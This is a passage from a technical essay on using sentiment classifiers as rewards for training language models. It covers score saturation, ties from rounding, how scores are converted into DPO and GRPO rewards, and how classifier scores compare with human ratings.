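Xu, Ren and colleagues replaced the classifier with a language model and used the average of −ln(probability) per word as the reward, which has no upper limit. On Yelp, their system produced 49,600 different three-word sequences, compared with SeqGAN's 6,100, though it also wrote almost three times as many words. Human judges gave it a better average rank overall (1.51 against 2.12, where 1 is best) but a slightly worse one for fluency (1.66 against 1.54). The new reward differs in what it measures as well as in its scale, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from avoiding saturation. Also,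 a discriminator trained alongside the generator isn't an off-the-shelf classifier, though its probabilities come from the same kind of curve.

### Rounding and ties

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so software rounds a probability to exactly 1 when it is closer to 1 than to the largest value below 1 that the number format can store. If the gap between that value and 1 is g, this happens when the log-odds exceed ln(2/g − 1). In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use to run neural networks with less memory and computation, g is 1/256 and the threshold is ln 511, or about 6.2. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals has the same effect.

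| How the score is stored | Largest value below 1 | Log-odds above which it becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 0.99 | 5.3 |
| bfloat16 | 0.9961 | 6.2 |
| Three decimals | 0.999 | 7.6 |
| float16 | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| Four decimals | 0.9999 | 9.9 |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |

Texts with log-odds of 7 and 12 both round to a score of exactly 1 in bfloat16, and no later calculation can recover their order. Ties also occur below 1, since bfloat16 has only 12 values between 0.95 and 1. The researcher's code has to break these ties, for example by keeping whichever text comes first.

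The remedy is to compare the logits, which are the scores before softmax. If a service returns only probabilities, comparing the probabilities of the negative class may help, because floating-point formats have much finer steps near 0 than near 1. At log-odds of 20, the positive probability is exactly 1 in float32, but the negative probability is about 0.000000002, which float32 can still distinguish from the value at log-odds of 21. This fails if the service rounds its output to a few decimals. Logits can also tie if the model runs in a low-precision format such as bfloat16, whose values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart.

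Some models also compress the numbers from which they compute the logits. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the RoBERTa classification head, which SiEBERT uses, passes the encoder's output through a dense layer and then through the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. This bounds the logits, as layer normalisation does. The gap between the two classes' logits can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between their weights in the final layer, plus the absolute difference between their offsets.

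This bound is also too loose to prevent saturation. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 of these numbers, so if the weights of the two classes differed by 0.03 on average, the gap could reach about 31, well above every threshold in the table. The tanh can still shrink differences between strongly positive texts, because such texts may push many of the numbers close to −1 or 1, where tanh is nearly flat. The model computes log-odds after the tanh, so they can't restore those differences.

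Converting unrounded scores to log-odds does not change their order, because ln(p/(1 − p)) rises whenever p rises. If a classifier wrongly scores one text at 0.9997 and a better one at 0.9975, their log-odds are about 8 and 6, so the ranking is still wrong and the mistake looks larger. Temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a positive constant, also leaves the order unchanged.

The choice of scale does affect the size of differences between scores, so it can affect averages. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with the distilbert-imdb classifier as the reward. On the most negative prompts, the average score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after a version that concentrated on the worst cases. Because these scores are negative, they must be raw logits. If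 they are logits for the positive class, and the negative-class logit always has the same size and opposite sign, texts with these scores would have positive probabilities of 0.005, 0.089 and 0.293. The first improvement is twice as large as the second on the logit scale, but less than half as large on the probability scale.

Ties can come from the scoring rule as well as from rounding. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers that language models gave to questions about brands and industries. A classifier trained on tweets labelled each answer positive, negative or neutral. Neutral answers scored 0, and the others received the classifier's confidence in the winning class, with a minus sign for negative. Exactly 0 was the score for 91.85% of answers, so two answers picked at random would tie about 84% of the time.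 A neutral class avoids forcing neutral text into a positive or negative label, but this scoring rule gives no way to rank the texts within that class.

Asking a language model for a number instead doesn't eliminate ties. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that such scores cluster at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. Depending on the scale, 39% to 48% of texts received a low sentiment score, 32% to 44% a high one, and only 8% to 27% one in the middle.

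### What two labels leave out

The DistilBERT sentiment model was trained on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. According to *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019), at least three people labelled each phrase in the treebank, and the labels have five grades, from very negative to very positive. SST-2 drops these degrees by merging "positive" with "very positive" and "negative" with "very negative".

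After the merge, the loss does not depend on the order of sentences within a class. Suppose a very positive sentence has log-odds of 4 and a mildly positive one has log-odds of 6. Their losses are about 0.018 and 0.002. If the two sentences swapped scores, the total loss would stay the same. Training therefore does not directly push the model to score the very positive sentence higher.

Scores may still partly reflect how positive a text is. Strong praise often contains more obviously positive words than mild praise, and labels contain some information about degree when annotators disagree. If a third of the labels on lukewarm reviews are negative, the predicted probability of a positive label that minimises the loss is 0.67 for those reviews and close to 1 for enthusiastic ones. But labels don't provide this information when all annotators agree, and those are the texts whose scores saturate.

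In a related experiment, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns about the strength of a preference when its training data show only which response was preferred. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs of responses. A DPO-trained model has an implicit reward for each response, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before. The researchers compared the difference in implicit reward within each pair with the difference in the scores that other language models had given the two responses.

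The trained model identified the better response in 71% of pairs, but the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences was only 0.30. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The model was therefore much better at picking the better response than at judging how much better it was. When Chittepu and colleagues added information about which of two preferences was stronger, the correlation rose only to about 0.37, so the lack of that information can't explain all of the weakness. The parallel with sentiment is also loose, because these labels compared two responses and a sentiment label describes one text.

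### Certainty and intensity

Suppose a classifier's probabilities were perfect, so that a score of 0.99 meant 99 of 100 readers would call the text positive. "This was a pleasant film" and "This is the best film I have ever seen" might both score 0.99. Both scores would be correct, but they would not show which review was more enthusiastic.

Parikh and Grauman (2011) made this distinction for images. They argued that the degree to which an image has an attribute differs from a binary classifier's probability that the attribute is present. For each attribute, they trained a ranking function on pairs of images in which one showed more of the attribute than the other.

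Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model trained on the treebank's five grades, numbered 0 to 4, might give one review a probability of 0.98 for "positive" (grade 3) and 0.02 for "very positive" (grade 4), and give another 0.40 and 0.60. Ranking the reviews by the probability of the most likely label puts the first on top, 0.98 to 0.60, even though the second has the more positive prediction. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.02 and 3.60, which is the right order, but a two-class model has no grades to average.

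Many weak cues can also add up to a near-certain score. In a simple classifier that sums the evidence from each word, "nice" might contribute 1.2 to the log-odds and "masterpiece" 3.0. A review that used "nice" four times would then score 4.8, higher than one that used "masterpiece" once. Transformers combine words in more complicated ways, but a longer text still has more places where evidence for the label can appear.

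Certainty and intensity often go together. The annotators in *Emotion Ratings* (2021) answered separate questions about whether a sentence was emotional, how confident they were in that answer and how strong the emotion was, and the paper's subtitle calls intensity, confidence and agreement "entangled". *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) suggests that a class probability might serve as a measure of emotional intensity. In over 94% of its test cases, easy examples of unemotional posts had a probability of 0.85 to 0.99 for "not emotional", and difficult ones had 0.40 to 0.60. This is evidence that the score separates clear cases from borderline ones, but it doesn't show whether the score can rank two clear cases, which is what a researcher needs when both texts score above 0.99.

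Graded human ratings are a more direct test. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, used confidence as a stand-in for intensity in human-written fairy tales, hymns, prose and poetry. They coded the three-class scores as Żatuchin's study did, with 0 for neutral and otherwise the confidence with a positive or negative sign. The scores clustered at 0 and the two extremes, a pattern they call "pseudo-trinary".

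The formula causes part of this clustering. The winning class among three must have a probability of at least 1/3, so no nonzero score can fall between −1/3 and 1/3. A text with probabilities of 0.45 positive, 0.44 neutral and 0.11 negative scores 0.45, but if the first two numbers were swapped, it would score 0. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one would avoid this jump, giving scores of 0.34 and 0.33.

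Even so, the better of the two multilingual classifiers had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings. Lyngbaek and colleagues reached 0.66 with a different method. They separately averaged the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent sentences) of clearly positive and clearly negative examples, then drew a line from the negative average to the positive one. A new sentence's score is its position along that line. The scores spread out smoothly because the method doesn't push examples towards the extremes.

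Their examples came from the same collection as the test sentences, which could have given the method an advantage. In a follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built the line from other collections, including Facebook posts, and still got correlations of 0.64 and 0.65 on the literary texts, which suggests that the advantage was small. The method needs only positive and negative examples, so a two-way division can support a useful continuous score. However, the researchers used graded ratings to choose those examples, and they found that neutral sentences lie off the line, on a curve.

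### Why ranking gets worse as the generator improves

A simple model shows how much the order within a class matters. Suppose a classifier separates positive from negative texts perfectly but orders the texts within each class at random. A fraction q of a generator's outputs is positive, and a researcher uses the classifier to decide which of two randomly chosen outputs is more positive.

The two outputs belong to different classes with probability 2q(1 − q), and the classifier then always ranks them correctly. Otherwise it is right half the time. Its accuracy on pairs is therefore

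2q(1 − q) + ½[1 − 2q(1 − q)] = ½ + q(1 − q).

| Positive outputs (q) | Pairs with one text from each class | Pairs ranked correctly | Spearman correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 32% | 66% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 18% | 59% | 0.27 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 55% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 2% | 51% | 0.03 |

The classifier labels every text correctly in every row, but its ranking of pairs gets closer to chance as the generator improves. In the Quark experiment, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 95% during training. If the model above described the classifier in that experiment, the classifier's accuracy on random pairs would have fallen from 75% to 55% over the same period.

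The classifier can do even worse on pairs of texts that share a prompt. Suppose half the prompts always lead to positive texts and the other half always lead to negative ones. Then q is 50% overall, but no prompt produces one text of each class, so the classifier ranks only half of the same-prompt pairs correctly. More generally, if the share of positive texts varies between prompts, the proportion of same-prompt pairs with one text of each class falls below 2q(1 − q) by twice the variance of that share.

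Best-of-n selection has the same problem. If all possible outputs are ranked from 0 (least positive) to 1 (most positive), a text picked at random has an average rank of 0.50, and the most positive of four has an average rank of 0.80. When the classifier in the example picks from four texts, its choice has an average rank of 0.72 if half of all outputs are positive, but only 0.525 if 95% are, because it can only avoid the few negative texts.

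A real classifier probably does better than chance within a class. If it ranks same-class pairs correctly with probability w, its overall accuracy is 2q(1 − q) + w[1 − 2q(1 − q)], which is close to w when nearly all outputs are positive. Even people find fine distinctions difficult. In a small pilot for *Seeing stars*, a study of star ratings in film reviews, people ordered two reviews correctly 83% of the time when the ratings differed by one star and 69% when they differed by half a star, though accuracy varied widely between people. A classifier with w = 0.69 would rank 84.5% of pairs correctly at q = 50% and 72% at q = 95%.

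Correlations over a whole sample can hide a poor ranking within each class. The last column of the table is 3q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of texts that are positive. Ranks scaled between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and the average ranks of the two classes always differ by 1/2, so the difference between the classes accounts for a variance of q(1 − q)/4, or 3q(1 − q) of the total. On a sample that is half positive, a classifier that separates the classes perfectly but orders the texts within each class at random still gets a correlation of 0.75.

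Published correlations on generated text are about this high. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compared three sentiment measures with human ratings of 100 machine-written sentences, each rated by two people. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 for a BERT classifier trained on SST, 0.75 for Google's sentiment service and 0.67 for a simple count of positive and negative words. A measure could reach these correlations with almost no ability to order texts within a class, especially if the raters used only a few grades. With just two grades, the classifier in the example would reach 0.87 on a half-positive sample. To measure the ranking ability that best-of-n selection and preference pairs need, a researcher would have to correlate the scores with graded human ratings among the positive texts alone.

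## Turning classifier scores into rewards and preference pairs

To train a language model with a classifier, researchers have to turn the classifier's output into a reward for each text or a label for each pair of texts. They have done this with sentiment classifiers in at least four ways. All four usually rank two texts in the same order, but they differ in how much higher they score the better one, and that changes what the language model learns.

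### Four conversions

The log-odds reward is r = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. In an early experiment at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds to reward GPT-2's continuations of book excerpts. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to SiEBERT's probabilities. The formula divides by zero if the software rounds p to 1. Subtracting the negative logit from the positive one gives the same number and is safer.

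A second option is to use only the positive logit as the reward. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha et al., 2025) did this with distilbert-imdb, whose positive logit typically lies between −3 and 3. This reward can rank texts differently from the positive probability. Suppose one text has a negative logit of −1.0 and a positive logit of 2.0, and another has 1.0 and 2.5. The differences between the logits are 3.0 and 1.5, so the positive probabilities are 0.953 and 0.818. The second text gets the higher reward even though its positive probability is lower.

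The positive logit equals half the log-odds plus half the sum of the two logits, which softmax ignores. That sum probably varies little, because each step of cross-entropy training changes the final-layer weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts. The two logits therefore tend to be similar in size and opposite in sign, and ranking two texts by positive logit gives a different order from ranking them by log-odds mainly when their log-odds are similar. Such pairs are common when a good model writes both texts. A policy can also increase a reward based on the positive logit by raising both logits by the same amount, which leaves the positive probability unchanged.

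Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) also used distilbert-imdb in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, but with a third formula. The reward is 1 − p(NEG) if the classifier labels the text negative and 1 + p(POS) if it labels it positive. With two classes, 1 − p(NEG) equals p(POS), so the reward is p(POS) below the 0.5 threshold and 1 + p(POS) above it, and no text can score between 0.5 and 1.5.

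| Positive probability | Log-odds | Positive logit, if the logits mirror each other | Probability with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.49 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.51 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 1.999 |

With the jump, raising the classifier's score from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 1.02 to the reward, more than twice as much as raising it from 0.51 to 0.99. On the log-odds scale, the same two increases add 0.08 and 4.56.

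The fourth conversion is a hard choice, in which the researcher marks the higher-scoring text as better and discards the scores. Probabilities, log-odds and the formula with the jump all give the same labels, apart from rounding, but the positive logit can give different ones.

### The DPO sentiment experiment

The best-known use of the hard choice is in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO. They wanted to compare DPO with reinforcement learning on a task where they could measure the reward exactly, and chose writing positive film reviews. The experiment went as follows:

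1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews. The result served as the reference policy.
2. They took 25,000 review openings, each 2 to 8 tokens long, and had the reference policy write four completions for each.
3. SiEBERT scored the completions. Four completions form six possible pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher positive probability counted as better. This makes 150,000 pairs.
4. They trained one set of models on the pairs with DPO. For another set, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and then used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise its scores. A third set, called PPO-GT, used PPO with SiEBERT's own scores as the reward.

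For each pair, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function, y₁ is the better text, y₂ is the worse one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The two terms inside the sigmoid are the implicit rewards of the two texts. The classifier's scores don't appear in the loss at all. Before training, both implicit rewards are 0, so every pair has the same weight of 1/2 in the first update, however close its scores were.

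Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across all methods, with different settings. After every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward on test prompts and the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, and it also beat PPO-GT. Rafailov and colleagues don't specify whether PPO-GT received probabilities, logits or log-odds, which makes its comparison with DPO harder to interpret.

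They also describe no minimum score difference. Since they made six pairs from every four completions, they seem to have kept the near-ties.

Hard choices also leave DPO without a natural stopping point. If one text always beats another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, just as a classifier's loss keeps falling on separable data. In practice, the length of training limits the gap, as does the fact that all the texts share one network.

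However, discarding the size of the difference doesn't always make training much less effective. Ziegler and colleagues simulated a labeller who always picked the continuation with the highest log-odds out of four. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices raised the log-odds almost as well as direct access to the log-odds did.

### Later experiments with the same design

Amini and colleagues reused the IMDb design to test a version of DPO that takes the size of the difference into account. They generated two completions per prompt and dropped a pair only if its rewards were exactly equal. Their loss is

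−ln σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂ − Δ), with Δ = ln(r₁ − r₂),

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the implicit rewards of the better and worse texts, and r₁ and r₂ are their classifier rewards. The offset Δ is the gap that the policy has to exceed. It is negative when the classifier rewards differ by less than 1.

They kept near-ties, but this offset gives them almost no weight. If d is the difference between the classifier rewards, a pair's weight in the first update is σ(ln d) = d/(1 + d). Two texts with probabilities of being positive of 0.9991 and 0.9996 get a weight of about 0.0005, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. But the jump in the reward distorts the weights near the threshold, so a pair at 0.49 and 0.51 gets more weight (0.50) than a pair at 0.51 and 0.99 (0.32).

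Amini and colleagues compared the methods by looking for runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. They repeated the test with a hate-speech classifier as the reward for less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut the average toxicity score almost in half. Ordinary DPO barely changed the score with that many pairs, but came closer to the offset's result with more data.

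With the plain difference, r₁ − r₂, as the offset on the film reviews, models reached a reward of about 0.8 only at a KL divergence of around 1, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm. The logarithm may work better because it reduces the influence of near-ties, whereas a plain difference of 0.0005 leaves a near-tie with a weight of almost exactly 0.5. The experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

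Xu, Ye and colleagues kept SiEBERT and used five-word openings of IMDb reviews, with models of 125 million and 7 billion parameters. They calculated a preference probability for each pair of texts and drew the label at random with that probability, so the higher-scoring text was not always marked as better. This keeps pairs with nearly equal log-odds in the data, but their labels are close to coin flips.

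The film-review test by Bobbili and colleagues looks similar but comes from a different series of experiments. The prompt is the first 60 tokens of a review, and the model adds up to 60 more. The researchers then mark the continuation with the higher positive logit as better. In their evaluation, the classifier scores the prompt and continuation together, so at least half of the scored text comes from the original reviewer. A harsh opening can therefore keep the score low even if the continuation is positive.

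### From scores to preference probabilities

Xu, Ye and colleagues calculated their preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so their scale matters. Suppose two texts have positive probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99. Their log-odds are 6.91 and 4.60, so using log-odds as rewards gives a difference of 2.31 and a preference probability of σ(2.31) = 0.91 for the first text. Using the raw probabilities as rewards gives a difference of 0.009 and a preference probability of 0.502, which is almost even.

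| Positive probabilities of the two texts | Preference from log-odds | Preference from raw probabilities | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.502 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.690 | 1 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.520 | 0.505 | 1 |

Raw probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the preference probability can't exceed σ(1), or 0.73. Even if one text were certainly positive and the other certainly negative, 27% of randomly drawn labels would favour the negative one. Multiplying the raw probabilities by a constant before applying the formula would reduce this problem, but the researcher would have to choose the constant.

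If the classifier's probabilities are correct and a reader labels each text independently, 0.91 is the probability that the reader calls the first text positive, given that they call exactly one of the two positive. It does not mean that 91% of readers would prefer the first text. The reader would call exactly one text positive only about 1.1% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining time, they would call both positive, and the labels would give no reason to prefer either. If a coin flip settled ties, the first text would win 50.45% of the time overall, which is much closer to the result from raw probabilities.

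Log-odds have an advantage for DPO. If preference labels are drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the log-odds, the loss is lowest when the gap between two texts' implicit rewards equals the gap between their log-odds. This gives DPO a finite target, which it lacks when the higher-scoring text is always labeled as preferred. In principle, reinforcement learning with log-odds as the reward and the same β has the same target.

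### Rewards normalised within a group

Some reinforcement-learning methods rescale rewards, which can undo the researcher's choice of how to convert scores into rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, the policy generates several texts for the same prompt. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes texts with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

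Suppose a classifier gives four texts rewards of 0.9991, 0.9993, 0.9994 and 0.9996. The average is 0.99935 and the standard deviation is about 0.00018. After normalisation, the rewards are about −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Four texts with rewards of 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75 would get exactly the same values, so normalisation gives the negligible differences in the first group the same weight in training as differences 1,000 times as large.

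Switching to log-odds barely helps, since the normalised rewards would be −1.25, −0.39, 0.13 and 1.51. Rounding the probabilities to bfloat16 would remove the signal, because all four would become 1. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which can also shrink the normalised rewards. For the raw probabilities, a constant of 0.0001 reduces the size of the highest and lowest rewards from 1.39 to 0.89, which is still a large signal when the best and worst texts differ by only 0.0005.

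Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward on these prompts, because it widens the gap between the best and worst rewards from 0.0005 to 2.77 while β stays the same. A simple remedy is to skip groups whose rewards are nearly equal, or to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by normalising their learned reward model over samples from many prompts, so nearly equal rewards stayed nearly equal.

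### What each reward asks the policy to write

With a fixed reward and a KL penalty, there is a formula for the policy that training should ideally reach:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, recall that training maximises the average of r − β ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. Rearranging the formula gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r turns the average into

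β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals 0 only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimal policy.

In practice, training may stop well short of this ideal. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO's reward was still clearly below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

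According to the formula, training multiplies the probability of text A relative to text B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), so the conversion determines which improvements get a large factor. The table shows how much reward each conversion gives for three improvements, and adds a fifth conversion, ln p.

| Change in positive probability | Reward p | Reward log-odds | Reward ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
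| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 0.009 |

For a fair comparison, β has to match the scale of the reward. With raw probabilities and β = 0.1, a text scored 0.9 gains a factor of about 55 over a text scored 0.5. Log-odds give the same factor when β is about 0.55. With these settings, a text scored 0.999 gains a factor of 1.09 over one scored 0.99 if the reward is the probability, and 67 if it is the log-odds.

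A probability reward is nearly flat near 1, so making a clearly positive text more extreme adds almost no reward. Among texts that score near 1, the policy therefore keeps roughly the same mix as the reference policy. But the reward is just as flat near 0, so a policy that starts with very negative texts gains little reward for making them slightly less negative.

A log-odds reward reflects progress at both ends of the probability scale, but it keeps growing after a text is clearly positive, up to the largest gap that the classifier's logits can reach. Ziegler and colleagues expected their policy to write incoherent text if it maximised log-odds without a constraint, and they relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bounded reward is probably safer if the goal is text that readers will recognise as positive, because very high scores are a poor measure of how positive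 a text is. Log-odds make more sense when most of the starting texts are negative.

The ln p reward combines the two. It strongly penalises very negative texts and is nearly flat for positive ones. With β = 1, it also has a simple interpretation. Since exp(ln p) is p, the formula becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p(positive|x, y) / Z(x).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the reference policy would write y, given a positive label. Z is the overall probability of a positive label for that prompt. A researcher could sample from the same distribution without training by generating a text, keeping it with probability p, and otherwise trying again. If 60% of the reference policy's texts are positive, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

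With a smaller β, the ideal policy weights each text by p^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this is p¹⁰, the chance that ten independent readers would all label the text positive if p were correct for each of them. The weight is 0.90 when p is 0.99, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.001 when p is 0.5. These interpretations assume calibrated probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident, the policy fits the classifier's scores, which may differ from how readers would label the texts.

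### The classifier as ground truth

Rafailov and colleagues call SiEBERT the "ground-truth" reward in their experiment, which is true only because they defined the task as raising its score. That is reasonable for comparing training algorithms. The researchers could measure the reward every 100 steps without asking anyone to read the texts, and SiEBERT's mistakes didn't matter for the question of which algorithm raised its score more efficiently.

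Human judgements would have made that comparison much noisier. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time.

Xu, Ye and colleagues were testing a method that estimates how often one policy's texts would beat another's, and they needed to know the right answer to measure its error. They stipulated that SiEBERT's log-odds gave the true preferences, which averaged 0.681 for their DPO-trained policy over the reference policy. Their method combines a model of preferences with an estimate of the reference policy. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 comparisons, its mean squared error was 0.0004 when both parts were correct and 0.046 when both were wrong. This result concerns the estimation method, so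 it would hold even if SiEBERT classified sentiment poorly.

The stipulation doesn't support the claim that readers would find one algorithm's text better or more positive. Rafailov and colleagues themselves relied on an outside standard when they chose the classifier. They explain in an appendix that they switched to larger models because the default ones wrote low-quality text and gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards. They don't name the default classifier or explain how they judged it, but a reward can be inaccurate only by comparison with something else, presumably their own reading of the texts.

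Rafailov and colleagues say in their abstract that DPO is better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. An algorithm that raises a classifier's score more efficiently may also be more efficient at finding texts that the classifier overrates, in which case readers could prefer the other algorithm's output. They ran a human study for summaries but not for film reviews. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people about sentiment, most preferred the output of a model trained on human choices to that of a model trained on classifier scores.

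The formula that converts classifier scores into rewards can even change which algorithm earns more reward. Suppose a classifier gives every text from one policy a 0.95 probability of being positive. For a second policy, it gives nine out of ten texts a probability of 0.9999 and the rest 0.05. The first policy has the higher average probability (0.95 against 0.90), but the second has the higher average log-odds (8.0 against 2.9). A reported reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which formula they used.

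## Sentiment, style and toxicity scores compared with human ratings

To find out whether readers agree with a classifier, researchers ask people to rate the same machine-written texts and compare their ratings with the classifier's scores. They can compare averages, ratings of individual texts, or differences between systems. A classifier can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

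### Judging a rewritten sentence

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in a different style while keeping the rest of its content, for example by turning a complaint into praise. Researchers usually measure the style of the result with a classifier. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 papers on the task in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*. Of these, 77 measured style automatically, and 21 had no human evaluation. The papers used 23 different style metrics, and researchers had checked only 14 of them against human ratings. Ostheimer and colleagues counted a metric as checked even if the check came from a different style transfer task, so probably fewer than 14 had been checked on the task they were used for.

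*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) reports one of these checks. Three systems rewrote Yelp reviews from positive to negative or the reverse. For 244 texts per system, three raters compared the original with the rewrite and scored the difference in style from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely different).

The usual metric scores only the rewrite. Mir and colleagues proposed comparing it with the original, using the Earth Mover's Distance. This is the smallest amount of work that turns one probability distribution into another, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. With two classes, the distance is simply the change in the probability of the target style. Mir and colleagues made it negative when a rewrite moved away from the target, which gives

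D = p(target | rewrite) − p(target | original).

Suppose the target sentiment is positive. A rewrite that raises the probability of positive from 0.05 to 0.90 gets a score of 0.85. If the original's probability was already 0.60, the same rewrite gets 0.30. A rewrite that lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.20 gets −0.10.

Mir and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between each of the two metrics and the average human rating. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line. Averaged over the three systems, the correlation rose from 0.516 to 0.543 with one classifier and from 0.537 to 0.558 with another, but these gains are smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 0.045 on each figure. A large gain was unlikely because D nearly equals the rewrite's own score whenever the original scores close to 0 for the target style. The raters had also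 scored the amount of change, which favours a metric that measures change.

Even the best of these correlations leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained.

### Ties and the comparison with GPT-4

More recent work compares classifiers with language models that act as judges. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings of rewrites that changed sentiment or removed toxicity. The rewrites came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and fine-tuned versions of an older model, BART. The classifier was the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task, so it was not strictly off the shelf.

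For each method, the table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings, then the Kendall correlation. Kendall correlation measures how often the method's scores and the human ratings put a pair of texts in the same order.

| Task | Classifier's label | Classifier's confidence | GPT-4, scale of 1 to 5 | GPT-4, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
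| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Detoxification, English | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Detoxification, Hindi | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.59 |

In every row, the classifier's confidence has a lower Kendall correlation than its plain label. This looks odd, because the label is only the confidence cut at a threshold. Ties probably explain much of it. The usual version of Kendall correlation, tau-b, is

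τ = (C − D) / √(N₁ · N₂),

where C is the number of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, N₁ is the number of pairs without a tie in the first set, and N₂ is the number without a tie in the second.

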